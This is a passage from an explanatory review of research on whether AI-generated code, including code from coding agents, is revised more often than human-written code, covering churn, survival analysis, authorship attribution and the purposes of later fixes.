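# Why AI-generated code may need more refinement: missing project context, coding standards and trial-and-error prompting

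## What counts as refining code, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, write a large and growing share of the world's software. Programmers can paste a chatbot's answer into a project, accept suggestions as they type, or give a whole task to a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Most code changes after it is first written, but a common claim is that AI-written code changes more, or sooner, than code that people write. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this claim in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ChatGPT*. They collected code changes whose developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and found that the lines resembling ChatGPT's answers changed sooner than the rest. They guessed at three reasons: the model lacks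 knowledge of the project, its code does not meet the project's standards, and developers use it to try things out.

Later studies disagree on whether the difference exists, partly because they counted different changes as revisions, tracked the code for different lengths of time, and used different methods to identify AI-written lines.

### From first draft to later commits

A software project keeps its files in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. A programmer (or a model) writes a first version on a separate copy and revises it, often for hours, before anyone else sees it. The programmer then saves the work as a commit, a snapshot of the edited files with a date, an author's name and a short message such as "fix login error". One or more commits go into a pull request (PR), a proposal to add them to the project's main code. As GitHub's *About pull requests*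 describes, reviewers discuss the proposal line by line, automated checks such as tests run against it, and the programmer updates it in response. When the reviewers approve and the checks pass, someone merges the PR into the main code. Any alteration after that is a later commit. Small projects often skip the PR.

Code can be revised before or after it is merged, and the two kinds of revision leave very different traces. Most studies use the repository's history, which doesn't record changes made in the programmer's editor before the first commit. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analyses 53,600 edits by developers, including what they did to AI suggestions after accepting them. Of the snapshots it classified, 56% changed what the code did and 14% improved its quality, for instance by fixing a syntax error or adding a comment. Developers mostly kept a suggestion nearly whole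 or deleted it entirely. The deleted suggestions never reach a repository, so studies of merged code leave them out.

Developers may revise a line of code because it was wrong, but also because the project gained a feature, a supplier changed its software, or a colleague preferred a clearer name. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), an influential report from GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, described code that changes within two weeks as "incomplete or erroneous" when its author first wrote it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) instead treated modifications as neutral, since developers also modify code to add functionality. The neutral reading is safer, because a programmer who commits half a feature on Monday and finishes it on Thursday may revise Monday's lines without correcting a mistake.

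The amount of "modified" code depends on how the word is defined. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a follow-up study, illustrates this with a short program that takes 10% off a price. One edit renames a variable and raises the discount to 20%. Another adds a condition so that only prices above 100 get the larger discount. A plain count of changed lines includes both edits. A stricter count, which includes only changes to the code's structure, leaves out the renaming and the increase to 20%, even though the increase changes what customers pay. Neither count identifies faults in the code.

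### Churn, survival and the hazard ratio

Three measures recur in the research. Suppose a project merges twenty new lines on the same day, ten written by an AI and ten by a person, and someone tracks them for thirty days. Four of the AI-written lines change, on days 2, 4, 5 and 9, and four of the human-written lines change, on days 3, 20, 22 and 25. The other twelve stay the same.

Code churn is the share of newly written lines that someone changes or deletes within a set time, often two weeks. Here churn is 40% for the AI-written lines and 10% for the human-written ones, because only one of the changes to the human-written lines falls in the first two weeks.

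Code survival is how long a line stays unmodified after it is merged. Researchers usually plot the share of lines still intact on each day. The curve for AI-generated code drops to 60% by day 9 and then stays flat, while the curve for human-written code stays at 90% until day 20 and falls to 60% on day 25. The two are level at the end of the month.

That curve is harder to draw from real data, because lines enter a project on different dates but observation ends for all of them at once. A line still intact at that point is "censored", meaning the researcher knows only that it lasted at least that long. The standard method for handling this is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n). For each date up to t on which lines changed, d is the number that changed and n is the number still intact and under observation just before. For the AI-written lines this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7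 = 6/10, the same as simple counting. The formula is useful when some lines drop out of observation early, because it counts them for exactly as long as they were observed.

The hazard ratio (HR) compares how likely AI-written and human-written lines are to change at any given moment. Its simplest version divides each group's number of changes by the total days its lines stayed intact, then divides the AI rate by the human rate. The ten AI-written lines stayed intact for a total of 200 days (2 + 4 + 5 + 9, plus six lines at 30 days each) and changed four times, or 2 changes per 100 line-days. The human-written lines stayed intact for 250 days and also changed four times, or 1.6 per 100. Dividing 2 by 1.6 gives an HR of 1.25. An HR above 1 means that AI-written lines change sooner than human-written ones.

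The same twenty lines yield a fourfold gap, no gap, or a gap of 25%, depending on the measure, and each figure is correct. A two-week churn figure leaves out the later changes to the human-written lines. A single hazard ratio averages over a month in which the AI-written lines were far more likely to change at the start and did not change at all after day 9. The ratio can also shift over time in real data. Rahman and colleagues found that theirs did, so they also calculated it separately for the first 14 days, for days 14 to 90, and for everything later.

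Published hazard ratios normally come from Cox regression, a method that adjusts for other differences between the groups. The model in *Will It Survive?* has this form:

h(t) = h_r(t) × exp(β₁·agent + β₂·log(1 + lines added) + β₃·log(1 + files changed))

Here h(t) is the rate at which a line changes on day t after the merge, and h_r(t) is the underlying rate for repository r. The variable "agent" equals 1 for lines from a coding agent and 0 for human lines, and the other two terms adjust for PR size. The hazard ratio is exp(β₁). Because each repository has its own underlying rate, the model compares AI-written lines only with human lines in the same project, so AI code doesn't appear to change more often just because it is concentrated in busy projects.

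The result can also depend heavily on whether every line or every PR counts equally. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a repository with 100 human PRs. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody changes. The measured share of human code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every PR does. Rahman and colleagues weighted PRs equally in their main analysis because they wanted to measure the typical contribution, and they also reported the line-weighted result.

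The other choice is how to track a line as the file changes. If a colleague inserts three lines at the top of a file, everything below moves down, and software that looks for a line at its old position may wrongly report a change. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand for their follow-up. Tracking by line number was right in about 36% of the cases where it reported a modification, while tracking that follows a line through moves and renamings was right in about 99%.

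### Who wrote the line?

All three measures require knowing whether AI or a human wrote each line, which source code does not record. Researchers get this information from comments in which developers admit using AI, data attached to pull requests, or logs the code editor keeps as the code is written.

Programmers leave comments in code as notes for human readers, and some include phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT". *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) introduced the term "self-admitted" use for such references. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, ran 480 search queries over public Python and JavaScript code and collected about 35,000 comments. They discarded 7,697 of these, more than a fifth, as false positives. One cause of false matches was people named Claude.

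Undisclosed AI use is a larger problem, and harder to fix. Code from developers who use AI without mentioning it is counted as human-written, and nobody knows how closely the developers who do mention it resemble those who don't. Przymus and colleagues had the same difficulty with their ChatGPT links and had to guess, counting a line as ChatGPT's if it was at least 60% similar to something in the conversation.

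In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate "AI-generated" code, which a model produced entirely, from "AI-involved" code, which may include human edits. They also wrote rules for how much code a comment covers. A comment just above a function (a named block of code that does one job) normally covers that function, and one at the top of a file covers everything below it. Checking by hand, they judged the rules correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. For comparison, they used human code written in the same repository before the first sign of AI. This keeps hidden AI use out of the human group, but it means comparing code from different periods in a project's life. To reduce this problem, they used only periods when the project's size was stable.

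Pull-request data cover far more code. AIDev, a public dataset, holds 932,791 PRs from five coding agents, identified by marks such as an agent's own account, a branch name that begins with "codex/", or a line crediting Claude as co-author. These marks show that an agent contributed to a PR, but not who wrote each line, since a developer can add commits before the merge.

Rahman and colleagues read the commits in 325 merged agent PRs from the AIDev dataset. In 218 (67.1%), the agent made every substantive change. The remaining third or so were not demonstrably the agent's work alone. Of all the PRs, 71 (21.8%) had real contributions from both the agent and a person, 20 (6.2%) had substantive changes only from a person, and 16 (4.9%) were unclear. A second rater independently labelled 100 of the PRs and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

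The human group also contains mislabelled PRs. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues examined 200 PRs that AIDev lists as human and estimated that 5.5% showed AI authorship of the code or the description, while 21% came from ordinary automation bots, mostly ones that update a project's dependencies. The bots barely affect line counts, because they wrote only 676 of the nearly 379,000 lines in the human group. No check of this kind can detect AI help that leaves no trace in the PR. Labelling errors in either group tend to make the two look more alike than they are, which pulls a hazard ratio towards 1.

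Editor logs avoid most of the guessing about which code a model wrote. For *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) had records at Google of where each byte (roughly, each character) came from when it entered the code. They carried these records forward to the version the programmer submitted and gave each line an AI share, so that lines of mixed authorship didn't have to be labelled as entirely AI or entirely human. If a model supplies 30 characters of a 40-character line and the programmer types the other ten, the share is 0.75.

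The logs have limits too. Tran and colleagues pooled short completions, chat answers, agent edits and automated transformations into one AI signal, which doesn't distinguish a half-line completion from a day's work by an agent. The shares also cover only code of known origin, and few organisations control their programmers' tools tightly enough to keep such records. Detectors of AI-written code are no substitute for these records because, as Tran and colleagues note, they perform poorly on models and settings other than those they were built for.

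### What the model has in front of it

A language model writes code by continuing a text that contains the developer's prompt and any project files the developer or the tool has supplied. Everything else it uses is general knowledge from its training. A chatbot in a browser has only what the developer pastes in. Przymus and colleagues suspected that developers pasted in a lot, because prompts behind commits had a median length of around 700 tokens (word fragments), several times that of prompts linked from pull requests. A coding agent can open files itself, but it still works only from the ones it has opened.

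Przymus and colleagues offered their three explanations as conjecture, and did not test them.

The missing-context explanation is that a programmer must know a project's existing functions, internal interfaces, design decisions and unwritten requirements to write a change that fits. A model without that knowledge produces code that may work by itself, but someone then has to rework it until it fits.

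Coding standards are a project's rules and habits for how code is written. Tools check some of these standards, and only the project's developers know others. One proposed reason AI-generated code may need more refinement is that it departs from these standards, so developers revise it to match them.

The remaining explanation is that people often ask a model for code to try out an idea, expecting to change it or throw it away. Such code would change often because its user is still deciding what to build.

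## Is AI-written code revised more often than human-written code?

Przymus and colleagues proposed their three explanations for a gap they had measured in code linked to ChatGPT conversations. Other researchers have since looked for that gap in far more code, and their results differ before and after merging. At Google, reviewers raised more objections to AI-written changes than to human-written ones before they were merged. Researchers who tracked individual lines after merging found that AI-written lines changed about as soon as human-written lines in the same projects, or later. Those who counted commits or edits to files got mixed results.

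### A rise in churn across all code

The idea that AI-written code is short-lived spread largely through GitClear's 2024 report. Harding and Kloster analyzed 153 million lines that programmers changed between 2020 and 2023. Two-week churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and they projected that it would reach twice its 2021 level in 2024. GitClear's 2025 report instead emphasized a fourfold growth in code clones, which are duplicated blocks of code.

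The churn figures combine AI-written and human-written lines, so the rise in the total doesn't show who wrote the lines that churned. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the lines in 2023, when total churn was 5.5%. If human lines still churned at the 2020 rate of 3.3%, AI lines must have churned at 14.3%. But both kinds could also have churned at 5.5%, perhaps because teams had begun to commit their work in smaller steps, so that edits once made before a commit now appeared in the history. Or AI lines could have churned at only 3.3% and human lines at about 6%.

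GitClear compared the periods before and after Copilot because it lacked a stronger signal of AI use, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a paper on finding the traces that coding agents leave in repositories. Those traces now provide such a signal, at least for code from agents.

In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues examined code churn in 151 repositories whose developers had acknowledged using AI, and found no general increase after adoption. This is evidence against a large effect in ordinary open-source projects. It is weaker evidence about whether AI-written lines are revised more often, because developers may mention AI only a few times in a large project, and a few short-lived functions would barely change its overall churn.

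### Revisions during review

Tran and colleagues had much better information about who wrote what, with byte-level records of 3.52 million changes to C++ code at Google. As with a pull request, another engineer reviews each change before it enters the shared code.

AI-written changes drew 1.39 times as many review comments as human-written ones, and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are discussions that the programmer must settle before the change can go in. Builds, in which software turns the code into a working program, failed about 1.3 times as often. Reverts, in which someone undoes a change after it has gone in, were slightly rarer, at about 0.9 times the human rate.

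These are the strongest figures for the view that AI-written code needs more work. They measure revision indirectly, because a programmer can settle a thread by explaining the code without changing it. They also come from one company, where developers chose which tasks to give to AI, and some of the gap may reflect that choice. The revert figure is consistent with review catching the problems before they could do harm, but also with AI getting the safer jobs. It is weak evidence about ordinary later edits, since a revert removes a whole change and most revisions touch only part of one.

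The gap is much smaller in open-source data. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared the number of commits in agent and human PRs by quarter. Agent PRs contained slightly more commits in the second half of the period, but the difference was negligible throughout. The paper tentatively suggests that developers may have given agents harder tasks as their confidence grew. Agent PRs also changed slightly fewer files.

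The two results can both be right, because commits are an imprecise measure of revision. One commit can answer ten review threads, and an agent may rewrite a function five times before it commits anything. The Google records are closer to what reviewers experience, so they deserve more weight on this point, at least for companies that review every change.

### Revisions after merge

Most of the research is about code after it has been merged, when it is in a public version history that anyone can examine. The agents studied include GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the AI code editor Cursor, and Cognition's Devin, to which developers hand whole tasks.

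The studies tracked different units of code. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) tracked commits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked the file that each PR changed most, while *To What Extent Does Agent-Generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked newly created files. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every added line, as Rahman and colleagues had done. The table's descriptions of the Popescu, Kraishan and Sawada studies come from the summaries in Rahman and colleagues' follow-up study.

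| Study | Code compared | What they followed | Time after the code was added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 151 projects that acknowledged AI use | Churn of the whole project | Before and after adoption | No general increase |
| Mao and colleagues | Commits with disclosed AI code, and human commits from the same repositories | Later edits to the committed files | 7, 30 and 90 days | Little difference at 7 days, more edits to AI code at 30 and 90 |
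| Popescu and colleagues | Commits by five agents and by people | Whether all the lines a commit added were still intact | 3 days, 1 week and 3 weeks | Human commits stayed intact more often than those of every agent, by small margins |
| Kraishan | PRs from five agents and from people in the same repositories | Later commits to the PR's most-changed file, relative to the PR's size | 90 days | Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor below the human level, Codex and Devin at it |
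| Sawada and colleagues | Files created in AIDev PRs | Later commits to each file | Months 1 to 6, as re-run by Rahman and colleagues | In the re-run, 0.156 commits a month to Devin's files, 0.140 to human files and 0.102 to those of the other agents |
| Xia and Miller | All commits merged in 182 repositories | Each added line | Up to 13 months | HR 1.11, not significant |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,794 PRs in 215 repositories | Each added line | 5 to 12 months | HR 0.83 with each PR weighted equally, 0.91 and not significant with each line weighted equally |

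Of these, the study by Mao and colleagues best supports the claim that AI-written code is revised more. An earlier version of their paper, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, reports that commits containing AI code received an average of 0.006 later edits within 7 days, compared with 0.002 for human commits. This gap mostly disappeared when they compared each AI commit with a matched human one. The gaps were larger at 30 days (0.031 compared with 0.003) and 90 days (0.050 compared with 0.004), and both remained after matching.

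At 90 days, AI commits had about twelve times as many later edits as human commits, but edits were rare, at five for every hundred AI commits. Most commits in both groups had none, and Mao and colleagues conclude that the extra work falls on a subset of commits that developers edit repeatedly. When someone did edit the code, the first edit came later for AI commits (after 26 days on average, against 11), though this difference weakened after matching. A count that stops at two weeks, like GitClear's, would therefore miss most of these edits.

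The choice of comparison may account for part of the gap. The human code came only from periods when a project's size was stable, and developers have fewer reasons to edit code in a project that isn't growing.

The design of Popescu and colleagues has a different weakness. A commit counts as intact only if every line it added is still there, so the measure depends heavily on how many lines a commit adds. If each line had a 1% chance of changing within three weeks, independently of the others, a ten-line commit would stay intact about 90% of the time and a hundred-line commit about 37% of the time. Two groups whose lines are equally stable would get different scores if one made bigger commits.

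Counting edits to files has the opposite problem, because nearly every file changes sooner or later. In a file-level version of their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that 84.2% of the files touched by agent PRs and 88.2% of those touched by human PRs had been modified again by the end of 2025. The hazard ratio was 0.97, which is no detectable difference. A file usually contains lines from many authors, so this measure treats an edit to someone else's function as a revision of the agent's code, even if the agent changed only one line elsewhere in the file.

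### What happens to individual lines

Tracking individual lines of code avoids this problem. Xia and Miller began with 2,860 public projects and kept the 182 that had steady activity from both agents and people, including at least three months of agent pull requests. They identified agent commits by author names, email addresses and signatures, then replayed each project's later changes to see whether and when each line changed. They used a Cox model to compare lines only within the same repository, adjusting for file type.

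The hazard ratio for changes to AI-written lines, compared with human-written ones, was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.85 to 1.45. At any moment, AI-written lines might therefore change anywhere from 15% less often to 45% more often than human-written ones. A larger share of AI-written lines lasted to the end of the study (75.8%, against 65.6% of human-written lines). But the AI-written lines were younger on average and had less time to change, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

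The average also hides large differences between projects. Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and found that almost all the variation reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. They then checked six characteristics, including the number of contributors and the amount of existing technical debt. Only the share of PRs merged without review had a clear association, with the ratio about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points. Together the six explained only 6% of the variation, so it is still largely unknown why AI code is short-lived in one project and durable in another.

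Rahman and colleagues directly tested GitClear's idea, which they called the "disposable code hypothesis". With each pull request weighted equally, agent-written lines changed later than human-written lines in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines.

During the first 14 days, the window GitClear used, agent and human code were revised at almost the same rate (hazard ratio 1.01). In that time, developers changed 9.6% of the human lines, 12.0% of Devin's, and 8.3% of those from the four agents that work under closer supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). After that, agent code was revised less often than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.85 between days 14 and 90 and 0.65 from then on. Mao and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the extra edits to AI code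 appearing after the first week.

The result held in several checks, but the difference was smaller. Some files change more than others regardless of who edits them, and adjusting for each file's age and recent activity moved the ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. Comparing only PRs for the same type of task, such as fixing a bug, gave a ratio of 0.87.

Timing was a bigger problem for the comparison. The supervised agents' PRs had a median merge date of June 18, 2025, compared with April 9 for human PRs, so the two groups covered different months of each project. When Rahman and colleagues compared lines merged in the same repository and the same month, the supervised agents' ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few months in few repositories contained both kinds of code, but timing may explain part of the agents' advantage.

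A selection effect also favours the agents. The data contain only merged PRs, and maintainers reject agent PRs more often than human ones. The merged agent code may have passed a stricter filter, so its later stability doesn't show that agents' average output is as good as humans'.

### Why the same code gives different answers

By November 2026 Rahman and colleagues had become concerned about how much their result depended on how they had measured it. They reanalysed the same 2,802 PRs in 88 ways, 44 for Devin and 44 for the supervised agents. Each analysis combined choices that a reasonable researcher could make. Because the data stayed the same, any change in the answer had to come from the method.

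The comparison depends heavily on which files are counted. Projects often store code that nobody writes by hand, such as copies of outside libraries or files that a tool generates, and updating one of these files can change thousands of lines at once. In this dataset, 96% of the 205,180 lines that the first study had identified as copied or generated came from human PRs, and most of them were in a single file. Removing these lines lowered the share of human lines that developers had changed from 46.5% to 25.0%, and raised the hazard ratio for the supervised agents, compared across all repositories, from 0.38 to 0.89. A researcher who kept them would have concluded that human code was much less stable, when the difference came largely from updates to copied and generated files.

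Tracking lines by number, rather than following them through moves, roughly doubled the modifications counted on a sample of the same lines, and it inflated the figures for human code more than Devin's. Devin's ratio was 1.29 when the software followed lines through moves and 0.99 when it used only line numbers. Neither ratio was statistically significant, but the choice of method could change a reader's impression of the result.

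**The result depends on whether every line or every PR counts equally.** In the real data, one huge PR made Devin's code look long-lived, whereas the huge PR in the earlier example of a repository with 100 human PRs made the human code look short-lived. Devin's PR, to a project called pdfme, added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of everything Devin wrote in the dataset, and developers changed only 4.8% of those lines. When Devin's five largest PRs are left out, developers changed 37.5% of its remaining lines.

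Devin's hazard ratio across repositories was therefore 0.90 when every line counted equally and 1.19 when every PR counted equally. It was 1.56 when Rahman and colleagues counted blocks of consecutive lines, which gives the most weight to Devin's many small edits. Removing the pdfme PR from the line-by-line analysis raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

I would not call any of these weightings wrong. Counting lines is better for estimating how much of a codebase will change, and counting PRs is better for deciding how much attention the next PR needs.

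Comparing revision rates across projects can mislead, because projects differ enormously in how fast they rewrite their code and the agents in this dataset rarely worked in the same ones. Only 10 of the 215 repositories contained code from both Devin and the supervised agents, and Devin's projects had more contributors than the rest. Within 30 days of the merge, developers had modified 51.7% of Devin's PRs and 46.0% of human PRs. But among the 31 repositories that contained both Devin and human code, Devin's PRs were less likely to change than human PRs (an odds ratio of 0.86, where 1 means equally likely), so the raw gap came from which projects Devin worked in.

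Even when the comparison is made within a single project, whether agents' or humans' code was changed more varies by project. In the wandb/weave repository, developers changed 17.2% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2% of those written by humans. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of the human ones, although the agents had written only 30 lines there.

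When a programmer reformats a file, hundreds of lines change together, so a statistical model that treats each line as independent will produce an interval that is far too narrow. Devin's code was estimated to change at 0.90 times the rate of human code. Treating all 644,177 lines as independent gave an interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which would suggest that Devin's code lasts longer. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, the interval widened to 0.43 to 1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code changing at less than half the human rate or at nearly twice that rate.

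This choice mattered most for Devin. Of the 88 analyses, 22 compared its code with human code across all repositories. Of those 22, 15 showed Devin's code changing sooner when lines were treated as independent, but only 3 did when the method accounted for lines sharing a repository. The next table counts the results of all 88 analyses under the second, more cautious method, where "no clear difference" means that the interval included 1.

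| Code | Comparison | Changed later than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | Across repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents | Within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | Across repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

With this many analyses, some will show a difference by chance. To estimate how many, Rahman and colleagues randomly shuffled the authorship labels on the PRs and reran all the analyses, repeating this 500 times. The shuffled data rarely produced as many "changed later" results as the supervised agents had, but about a third of the shuffles produced as many "changed sooner" results as Devin had. So the supervised agents' advantage is probably real in this dataset, while Devin's apparent disadvantage could easily be noise.

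The advantage comes mostly from Copilot. Its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. Claude Code shared only 13 repositories with human code and Cursor only 16, too few to say much about either.

Devin's 22 "no clear difference" results are weaker evidence than they seem that its code and human code are revised equally often. With 31 shared repositories, the analysis could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. It could miss a twofold increase in later editing, which would matter a great deal to a team.

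Rahman and colleagues also applied approximate versions of the other researchers' designs to their own data. When they pooled all agents and compared within repositories, as Xia and Miller did, they got a ratio of 0.92, compared with Xia and Miller's 1.11. Neither ratio differs significantly from 1, which would mean no difference, so the two results agree.

One study followed Popescu and colleagues in checking how many lines were still intact three weeks after the merge. Pooled across repositories, about 92% of human lines were intact, compared with 96% of Copilot's, 93% of Codex's, 89% of Devin's, 82% of Claude Code's and 77% of Cursor's. When the study compared each agent only with people in the same repositories, every difference disappeared except Copilot's advantage. The differences that Kraishan reported between agents disappeared in the same way.

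They did not re-run Mao and colleagues' design, so the extra edits in that study at 30 and 90 days remain unexplained. The AI code in that study also differs from the rest. It consists of snippets and files that developers marked as coming from a chatbot or assistant, most often ChatGPT, while the other studies mainly cover PRs and commits by agents that can read the project. Code pasted from a chat window may well need more attention later than code from an agent, but no study has compared the two under one method.

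### How old the code is

The figures GitClear published in 2024 end in 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. Mao and colleagues collected files from repositories up to 2025, and their human comparison code is older. In both studies by Rahman and colleagues, the agent-written lines were added to their projects between December 28, 2024 and July 30, 2025, and nearly all of the supervised agents' PRs date from May to July 2025. Sawada and colleagues used the same AIDev collection, which ends on August 1, 2025. Popescu and colleagues and Kraishan both included Codex, which OpenAI released in May 2025, so their Codex data dates from that month or later. Xia and Miller have the most recent code, from May 2025 to the end of May 2026, but they could track the newest of it for only a few days or weeks.

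None of these datasets contains code that agents wrote in the second half of 2026. Newer code may have lasted longer. Among PRs merged after Codex appeared, Rahman and colleagues found a ratio of 0.70 for all agents, compared with 0.83 over the whole period, and Devin's ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.61. But that comparison included only 133 Devin PRs, and the calendar problem described earlier may partly explain the result.

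Adding newer PRs from the same projects wouldn't settle the question. Between January and June 2026, Devin opened PRs in only 6 of the 215 repositories, and 724 of its 780 PRs went to one repository. Over the same months, Rahman and colleagues counted about 76,000 merged PRs across GitHub from Jules, Google's coding agent, and 11,000 from Kiro, another agent, but AIDev includes neither.

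## What are the later changes for, and who makes them?

Two pieces of code can change equally often for very different reasons. If developers mostly extended human-written code but mostly repaired AI-written code, the AI-written code would take more work to maintain even if the overall rates of change matched. The purpose of later changes can also help test the explanations that Przymus and colleagues guessed at, because each predicts a different kind of change.

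### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an online shop's software already has a function that rounds prices the way the tax office requires. A model without that function in its context writes a new one that rounds differently. A developer later corrects the rounding, or deletes the new function and calls the old one. Bug fixes and replacements like these should be more common in AI-written code than in human-written code if missing context drives revisions.

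Coding standards should lead developers to tidy the code without changing what the program does. A developer might rename a variable to match the rest of the project, reformat a file to pass an automated check, or split a long function in two.

Exploratory code should change early, and the person who asked for it should make the changes by rewriting it, adding to it or throwing it away.

A single later change can't prove why it was needed, because people also fix and extend code they wrote with full knowledge of the project. Replacing new code with an existing function is especially hard to spot, because the commit looks much like ordinary tidying. Counts of later changes to AI-generated code are therefore most useful when they can be compared with the same counts for human-written code.

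### First changes to code that admits AI use

Al Mujahid and colleagues studied the first change to Python and JavaScript code whose comments mention AI help. They traced each block of code through its project's history to the next commit that changed it, finding 12,996 such commits. Removing false matches and very short messages left 10,139 commit messages. Software grouped these into 388 clusters by similar wording, and the researchers sorted the clusters by purpose after reading keywords and sample messages.

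| Purpose of the first change | Messages | Share of messages with a clear purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or extending features | 2,769 | 36% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and cleanup | 1,465 | 19% |
| Fixing bugs | 1,304 | 17% |
| Configuration, dependencies and merging | 810 | 11% |
| Documentation | 709 | 9% |
| Testing | 432 | 6% |
| Data processing | 128 | 2% |
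| Logging and monitoring | 72 | 1% |

Another 1,028 messages, such as "first commit", were too vague to classify, and the remaining 1,422 fit no cluster.

These figures could support all three explanations. The feature extensions could be exploration, the bug fixes could come from missing context, and some of the cleanup clearly concerns standards. One message mentions PEP 8, the official style guide for Python. But developers also extend, tidy and fix human-written code, and the study has no human comparison group, so the table can't show whether any of these shares is unusually high for AI-written code.

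Many of the sampled repositories were probably personal projects, in which one person writes the code and then builds on it, since 8,349 of the 12,944 had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). A commit message also describes the whole commit, and a commit that adds a feature may change the AI-written block only incidentally.

### Do developers fix AI-written code more often?

Four groups of researchers have compared bug fixes in AI-written code with those in human-written code. Rahman and colleagues classified the commits that changed the lines they were already tracking, as did Xia and Miller. Sawada and colleagues classified the later commits to 508 files that agents had created and 508 that people had created in the same 100 repositories.

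Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted only how often another PR repaired a merged PR within 30 days. They searched for later bug-fix PRs that edited at least one of the same files, then had a language model judge whether each one really repaired the earlier change. When 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed were checked by hand, 54 were real.

| Study | What the researchers counted | AI-written code | Human-written code |
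|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first study | Share of modifying commits that fix bugs | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Share of lines that a bug-fixing commit changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Share of later commits to a file that fix bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Share of merged PRs with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |

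Xia and Miller provide the main evidence for extra repair work. At any moment, agent-written lines were 1.49 times as likely as human lines in the same repository to undergo corrective change (interval 1.05 to 2.12), and bug fixes accounted for most of the gap. The gap opened in the first few weeks and then stayed roughly constant. It is small in absolute terms, with about 13 more lines per thousand undergoing corrective change over six months. The count includes any line that a bug-fixing commit changes, even if the bug was in another line.

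In their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that later changes to agent and human code had nearly the same mix of purposes. The difference, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.080 on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (completely different mixes), where 0.1 already counts as small. Xia and Miller found a similar difference of 0.07.

The two studies' findings on fixes can still differ, because the share of changes that fix bugs is a different measure from the rate at which lines are fixed. Suppose developers change 40 of 100 human lines, 10 of them to fix bugs, and 28 of 100 AI-written lines, 7 of them to fix bugs. Fixes are a quarter of the changes in both groups, but developers have fixed more of the human lines because they changed more of them overall.

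Sawada and colleagues found fewer fixes to agents' files on either measure. Their counts work out to 0.36 bug-fixing commits per agent-created file and 0.56 per human-created one. But counts by file include edits to lines that the file's creator didn't write. The commit classifier was right only about 78% of the time, so a gap of five percentage points could come partly from its errors. Sawada and colleagues add that developers may avoid changing AI-written code they find hard to understand, or may not use some of it in production. Either would make the code look sound even if it weren't.

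Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's PR as for a human one in the same repositories (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Verified fixes are the most direct measure of the four, because a person or a model checked that the later PR repaired the earlier one. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

However, the dataset may exaggerate the gap. The researchers looked for fixes only among the PRs in AIDev, which contains just 6,618 human PRs from 818 repositories, about eight per repository, so many fixes made by people are probably missing. Since people make most of the fixes to human PRs, this would lower the measured fix rate for human PRs more than for agent PRs. The comparison also doesn't adjust for PR size.

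### How the labels change the answer

Most of these results depend on software that infers a commit's purpose, usually from its message. For their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues tested keyword rules and three language models against 618 commits labelled by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models 0.69 to 0.71. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits had a kappa of 0.68, so the models agreed with the hand labels about as well as two people agreed with each other.

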